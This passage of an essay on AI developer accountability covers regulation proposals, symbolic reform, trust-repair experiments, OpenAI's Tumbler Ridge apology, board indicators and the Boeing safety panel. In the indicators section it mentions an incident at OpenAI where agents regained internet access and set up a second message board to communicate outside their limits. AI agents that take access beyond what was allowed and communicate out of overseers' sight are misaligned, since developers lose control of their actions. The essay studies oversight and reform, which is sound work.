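Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller rivals. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models can't. This is a good objection to a rule that covers everyone, but a much weaker one to a rule with a size threshold, like New York's. However, a threshold could exempt smaller models, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too, especially ones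 that anyone can download and alter.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a different problem in response to Amodei's September essay. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead in the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slower race could suit it. The November plan partly addresses this objection, since Congress and the government would make and enforce the rules, but Amodei is still proposing them. Legislators should check in particular whether the waiting period would protect whichever company had the best model when it began.

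Amodei says Anthropic has started to follow the principles voluntarily. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and it delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. The company gave something up to take these steps, which makes the proposals more credible. But it could reverse the steps, as it reversed its earlier promise.

Political support for regulation is uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Yet at about the same time, OpenAI's founders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and the head of Microsoft's AI division said there was "no path forward without regulation". These leaders may want regulation but not the rules Amodei proposed. By early December, eleven weeks after his first essay, Congress had passed no AI regulation.

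The accord and Amodei's November plan both rely on internal controls and outside evaluators. They differ mainly in what happens when a company ignores an evaluator who says a test is unsafe. Under the accord, the matter goes to a committee of the company's own board, while under the plan a government could stop the test.

### How reform becomes symbolic

A reform can be as symbolic as a resignation. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt the structures that outsiders expect while daily work carries on much as before. An AI developer can set up a new committee and publish a new policy, for example, while its engineers still restart a halted test to keep to the schedule.

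Outsiders often reward a company for announcing a reform, even if it never follows through. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied companies that announced plans to tie executives' pay to long-term results. Share prices rose whether or not the company went on to use the plan. Companies that made these announcements were also less likely to face other, more substantial reforms. An AI developer that announces a safety committee soon after an incident may likewise reduce the pressure on it without changing anything.

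Most reforms that end up symbolic probably began sincerely. A company gives someone the power to stop work, and the first stop delays work by a week and annoys a vice-president. The next time, the person asks permission. A year later they still hold the title, but nobody can remember when they last used the power. So a board should ask when someone last stopped a run, how much time and money was lost, and what has happened to that person's career since. If nobody has ever stopped anything, the board should arrange a drill.

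Exceptions do similar damage more slowly. When Columbia launched, NASA had waivers in force for 3,233 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and it had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. Each one had presumably seemed reasonable when someone signed it. An AI developer that requires monitoring on every test will get requests to leave it off, for an urgent experiment or an old system that doesn't support it. The developer can safely grant some of these requests if each exception has a named owner and expires after 30 days, and the test stops unless someone renews the exception.

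## Testing whether trust is deserved again

Months after a company replaces a leader, withholds a bonus or rewrites its rules, outsiders have to decide whether to rely on it again. Researchers who study how trust recovers after a failure mostly measure how trusting people feel. O'Neill's distinction between trust and trustworthiness matters here because a company can win back trust it doesn't deserve.

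### Experiments on apology and denial

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant. Each student watched a video in which a recruiter tells the applicant that she was accused in her last job of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. Depending on the version, she had allegedly done this because she didn't know the tax code well enough, which calls her competence into question, or on purpose, which calls her integrity into question. She either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

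In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling by the state accountancy board that she was guilty or innocent. The table gives their average ratings on seven-point scales when they did not know the truth and when they learned that she was guilty.

| Accusation and reply | Her integrity, truth unknown | Willingness to hire, truth unknown | Her integrity, guilty | Willingness to hire, guilty |
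|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, apologised | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| Ignorance, denied | 4.27 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Deliberate, apologised | 2.73 | 3.57 | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Deliberate, denied | 4.39 | 4.45 | 2.72 | 2.82 |

When the truth was unknown, people accused of ignorance regained more trust by apologising, while those accused of deliberate misconduct regained more by denying it. Kim and colleagues explain that people tend to excuse one poor performance as a bad day, but take one dishonest act as proof of a dishonest character. Admitting a dishonest act therefore damages trust much more than admitting a poor performance.

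According to the paper, this rewards lying. Students who learned that she was guilty of deliberate misconduct rated her integrity about equally low whether she had admitted it or denied it. However, their willingness to hire her was 1.25 points lower if she had denied it.

Neither reply fully restored trust. In a pilot study with 71 other students, the accusation of deliberate misconduct lowered her integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14. After the denial in the first experiment, the rating was still only 4.39. All the participants were students judging a stranger, so the numbers may not apply to a regulator who has dealt with a company for years.

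Every version used the same tax return and changed only the explanation for the error. A company therefore benefits from describing its failure as a lack of skill and then apologising. "Our teams did not share what they knew" describes the July incident at OpenAI as a lack of skill, while "executives ignored a warning" would be an accusation about integrity. If the public forgives the company after hearing the first description, that isn't evidence that the description is true.

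*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found in two laboratory studies in two countries that declining to comment was a poor response to both kinds of accusation, because someone who does so neither disputes guilt nor promises improvement. A board may also get conflicting advice. According to Fuoli et al., crisis communication specialists have generally considered apology the best way to restore a company's image, whereas denial worked better in the trust experiments when the accusation was about integrity.

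Actions seem to affect trust in much the same way as words. *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression* (Dirks, Kim and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments on penance, in which the offender gives something up, and regulation, in which the offender accepts controls against a repeat. In two experiments, participants played a money game with a virtual partner who kept everything they had earned together. In the other two, they judged a fictional chief executive who asked employees to take a pay cut and then broke his promise to forgo dividends.

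Penance, regulation and apologies could all repair trust, but only to the extent that participants saw them as signs of repentance. This makes trust an unreliable measure of safety. A new monitoring system could restore trust in such an experiment because it makes the company look sorry, even if it misses most dangerous runs.

### Repairing trust in an organisation

Gillespie and Dietz (2009), in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, argue that findings about trust between two people do not transfer well to an organisation, where many people contributed to the failure and employees already know a good deal about it. In their theory, employees judge whether to trust their employer again using cues from its leaders, culture, strategy, procedures, outside regulation and public reputation.

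The company has to prevent a repeat by changing controls and incentives, which Gillespie and Dietz call distrust regulation, and it has to give positive signs of competence, concern and honesty, such as an apology or compensation. They expect controls to matter more after a failure of integrity, because even a dishonest company can behave well while people are watching.

They divide the process into four stages:

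1. The company promptly acknowledges the failure, expresses regret, promises an investigation and stops any danger it already understands.
2. It finds out what went wrong across the whole organisation and publishes the results. A rushed diagnosis does about as much damage as a very slow one.
3. It apologises for what the investigation found, compensates those harmed and makes reforms.
4. It checks whether the reforms worked and corrects them.

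The signals a company sends its staff also have to be consistent. If OpenAI expects staff to pause a suspicious run within 30 minutes but judges their managers on whether models ship on time, employees will be the first to notice the contradiction.

Gillespie and Dietz offered their theory's propositions for others to test. Two of the propositions show how far trust can diverge from the reasons for it. Gillespie and Dietz expect employees to be more impressed by controls that a company adopts voluntarily, since it might accept compulsory ones only to avoid a penalty. But a company can also drop a voluntary control, so a regulator may reasonably prefer a compulsory one. They also consider the fourth stage useful but not essential, because employees can regain their trust without it, though it is essential for finding out whether that trust is warranted.

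The paper acknowledges that frank disclosure may reduce trust at first. A board that judged its progress by a trust survey three months after the failure could therefore conclude that the disclosure had been a mistake.

### How much an action should change anyone's mind

An action is evidence of reform only if a reformed company is more likely to take it than an unreformed one. The likelihood ratio measures this as the chance that a reformed company would take the action divided by the chance that an unreformed one would.

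"Reformed" needs a definition that someone could check. For OpenAI, it might mean that if an alert like the one on 27 June came tonight, staff would stop the test and the right director would hear about it by morning.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has reformed in this sense. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The chief executive then resigns. If 60% of reformed companies and 50% of unreformed ones would lose their chief executive after such a failure, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 gives about 0.51, which is a probability of 34%, so the resignation raises the outsider's estimate by only about four percentage points.

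Now suppose the company instead passes an audit by outsiders who can go anywhere, read anything and interview anyone. If 80% of reformed companies would pass and only 20% of unreformed ones would, the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds that the company has reformed rise to about 1.71, and the probability rises to 63%. Failing would lower the probability to about 10%, so the company takes a real risk by agreeing to the audit.

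These percentages are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them with measured ones. They still help because people who use them have to say what they disagree about. If one director thinks unreformed companies rarely pass audits and another thinks they usually do, the two can argue about the audit instead of whether they like the chief executive.

Details of the action can change the ratio a lot:

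- If the company chooses which documents the auditors see, perhaps 60% of unreformed companies would pass. The ratio falls to about 1.3, and passing raises the probability only to 36%.
- If the chief executive gives up unpaid bonuses, hands over all messages and answers investigators' questions in public, an unreformed company is less likely to let it happen. A ratio of 2 would raise the probability to 46%.
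- If a second audit is truly independent and also has a ratio of 4, passing both raises the probability to 87%. If the second firm mostly reads the first firm's report, passing again adds almost nothing.
- If the company commissions five audits and publishes the best one, outsiders should give it much less credit. They need to know in advance which audits will take place.

When the law requires every company to submit to an audit, agreeing to one is no longer evidence that a company deserves trust, but the result still is. Compulsory audits also cover the companies that would never have volunteered, which are probably the ones people most need to know about.

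### Altman's apology to Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, two of them at home and the others at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June but had not told the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained why in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system had detected the account and people had reviewed it, but they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. After the police named the shooter, the company discovered that the shooter had a second account.

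Two months later, on 24 April, the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines (2026) published Sam Altman's letter of apology in full. Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" and promised to work with governments to prevent another such tragedy. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the letter was genuine and declined to add to it.

The apology admits a specific omission, which is better than only expressing regret. But it does not say who decided against a referral or name anything the company had changed. It also came a month after Altman had promised it to the province's premier and the town's mayor, when the main facts were already public. An unreformed company would have had nearly as much reason to publish it as a reformed one, so its likelihood ratio is probably close to 1. David Eby, the premier, was talking about the families' loss when he called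 the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to WFTV, but his description also fits its value as evidence of reform.

O'Leary's letter is more useful because it contains testable claims. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, since a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Most importantly, O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the June account to the police.

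The letter leaves some doubt about when this changed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which could have been before the shooting. If so, a review of old bans under the new criteria might have found the account in time. Global News asked for the exact date and reported that OpenAI had not answered similar questions the day before. The minister said the company would now review past cases, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this.

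The published rule doesn't show whether OpenAI has improved either. In a late April blog post quoted by Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI said it notifies police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The reviewers in June 2025 had looked for almost the same thing. Any improvement must therefore be in how staff apply the rule, which outsiders can't see.

Independent experts could test how well staff decide which users to refer to the police, using perhaps 100 old cases with names removed, including the June account and a few others that later led to violence. Most of the cases should be harmless, such as novelists describing a murder, because otherwise a company could do well by referring everyone, which would harm many innocent users. Staff who had never seen the cases would decide which to refer, and the experts would publish how many dangerous cases they missed and how many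 harmless ones they referred. Someone could test the ban by getting an account banned and trying to open another. The result would also bear on a claim in the lawsuits against OpenAI, reported by Futurism, that the company told banned users how to come back.

Those lawsuits also raise the question of whether this was a failure of competence or integrity. According to Claims Journal (2026), the plaintiffs allege that a safety team recommended a referral and company leaders vetoed it. Fortune, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees debated the matter and decided not to alert the police. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, denied the plaintiffs' claim that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, took part in the original decision. Altman has apologised for roughly the right thing if reviewers misjudged a hard case, but not yet for what matters most if executives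 overruled them to protect the company's image.

The apology did not end the dispute. Thirty more people who were present at the shooting sued on 2 September, as Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The Government of British Columbia (2026) promised to pursue both the company and its "decision-makers", and later that month sued OpenAI and Altman, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Sam Altman sued over Tumbler Ridge school shooting* (2026). None of this shows whether OpenAI has reformed, since even a careful company might contest damages in court, and a quick settlement might come from a careless company that wants to avoid handing over documents.

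### What to check after 30 days, 90 days and a year

A board can collect better evidence from ordinary operations. It should choose the indicators before it sees any results, and someone outside the management team should gather the data.

| Indicator | 30 days | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from alert to stop | Measure past alerts; run a first unannounced drill | Typical and slowest times | Repeat the drills at night and just before a release |
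| Near-miss reports | Count by team; check that each gets a reply | Compare the count with the severity | How many serious failures staff reported before outsiders noticed |
| Overdue fixes | Give every fix an owner and a date | Number overdue and age of the oldest | Outsiders retest finished fixes |
| Overruled safety objections | Start a log | Who overruled whom, and why | What happened to the tests and to the people who objected |
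| Repeat failures | List the causes the inquiry found | Any recurrence, even a harmless one | Recurrences of each cause |
| Staff survey | An outside firm runs the first one | Short follow-up with on-call staff | Full survey, comparing executives with everyone else |

Managers can game every one of these, often without meaning to deceive anyone.

The time from alert to stop depends on where measurement starts. For the July intrusion, it could start at the alert of 19 July or 11 days earlier, when the agents regained access to the internet. A company can also shorten its average time by raising the threshold for an alert, so that only obvious cases count. Investigators should measure from the first trace in the logs and plant some alerts themselves.

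Near-miss reports are the easiest indicator to misread. If reports rise from 20 to 60 in a quarter while serious failures stay at four, staff are probably speaking up more, as Danish air traffic controllers did once the law protected them. If serious failures also triple, safety is probably getting worse. A manager with a quota can produce 60 reports about trivial faults, so someone has to read a sample of the reports.

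Overdue fixes no longer show up as overdue if managers move the deadlines, or count a fix as finished once somebody has written a policy. The board should keep the original deadline next to the new one. It should also ask outsiders to try to reproduce the fault.

A log with no overruled objections could mean that managers always listen, that nobody dares to object, or that people withdraw their objections after a quiet conversation. The log should therefore record an objection when someone first makes it. The survey can include a question about whether anyone has withdrawn an objection under pressure.

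The number of repeat failures depends on how broadly the company defines a repeat. Someone counting software flaws could call the agents' second message board at OpenAI a new problem, while someone counting cases of agents communicating outside their limits would call it a repeat. The company should base its definition on the causes the inquiry found.

Staff surveys give unreliable results when people suspect their manager will recognise their answers, or when the company runs the survey just after paying bonuses. Questions about events work better than questions about attitudes because they are harder to answer out of loyalty. For example, the survey could ask "In the past three months, did you see a test continue after an alert that worried you?" instead of "Does this company put safety first?" The survey should include contractors and people who have recently left, and the company should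 publish the response rate.

#### Why a year without a disaster shows little

Whether another disaster has happened is a poor indicator of reform, though it is the most obvious one. Suppose an unreformed developer has a 90% chance of getting through a year without a serious accident, and a reformed one has a 98% chance. An accident-free year is then only about 1.09 times as likely if the developer has reformed. If the probability of reform starts at 30%, one such year raises it to about 32%, a smaller increase than the resignation produced. Five such years would raise it only to about 40%.

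Unannounced drills are much more informative because a company can run many of them. Suppose that staff at a reformed company stop a dangerous test in 90% of drills and staff at an unreformed one do so in 50%. If the staff stop nine tests out of ten, the probability of reform rises from 30% to about 94%. This assumes that the drills are independent of each other and that staff can't tell them from real alerts. If staff find out about the drills after the first one, the other nine provide little evidence of reform.

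An accident is still strong evidence against reform. With the same figures, one serious accident in the first year would lower the probability of reform to about 8%.

### How an expert panel assessed Boeing

Indicators can't show everything, so at some point people have to go in and ask questions. A good model is the panel that reported on Boeing's safety culture in February 2024, after the two 737 MAX crashes. The FAA appointed about two dozen experts from NASA, airlines, manufacturers, trade unions and elsewhere. One of them, the aerospace engineer Javier de Luis, had lost his sister in the second crash.

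Over about a year, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, examined seven surveys and held over 250 interviews at six of the company's sites. It compared what the company had written down with what people at different levels understood and did. It did not set out to explain a particular accident.

That comparison produced the most useful findings, most of which an auditor who had read only the documents would probably have missed. Boeing's written safety system followed international standards, but employees found the procedures complicated and constantly changing, and many did not know how the company measured safety. Some doubted that they could report a problem without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit of engineers who approve designs on the FAA's behalf, to protect them from pressure, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate through pay and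 the order of layoffs.

The panel made 53 recommendations, and the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan.

A similar panel at an AI developer could ask people at every level the same factual questions, such as who can stop a test tonight, what happened the last time somebody did, and whom they would tell if an agent reached the internet. If the head of research and the engineer on call give different names, the panel has found a fault that policy documents would not reveal. The panel should pick the interviewees itself from the full staff list, and managers should not learn who said what.

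The method has limits. The panel spoke to a tiny fraction of Boeing's employees, who numbered about 170,000, though it could interview a much larger share of the staff at a smaller AI developer. Interviews also depend on people being willing to talk, which is hard to achieve at a company where colleagues have recently lost their jobs after dealing with outsiders. A single visit can't show whether a company is getting better or worse, so the panel should return a year later. It should ask some of the same questions and some new ones, because managers may have coached their staff on the old ones by then.
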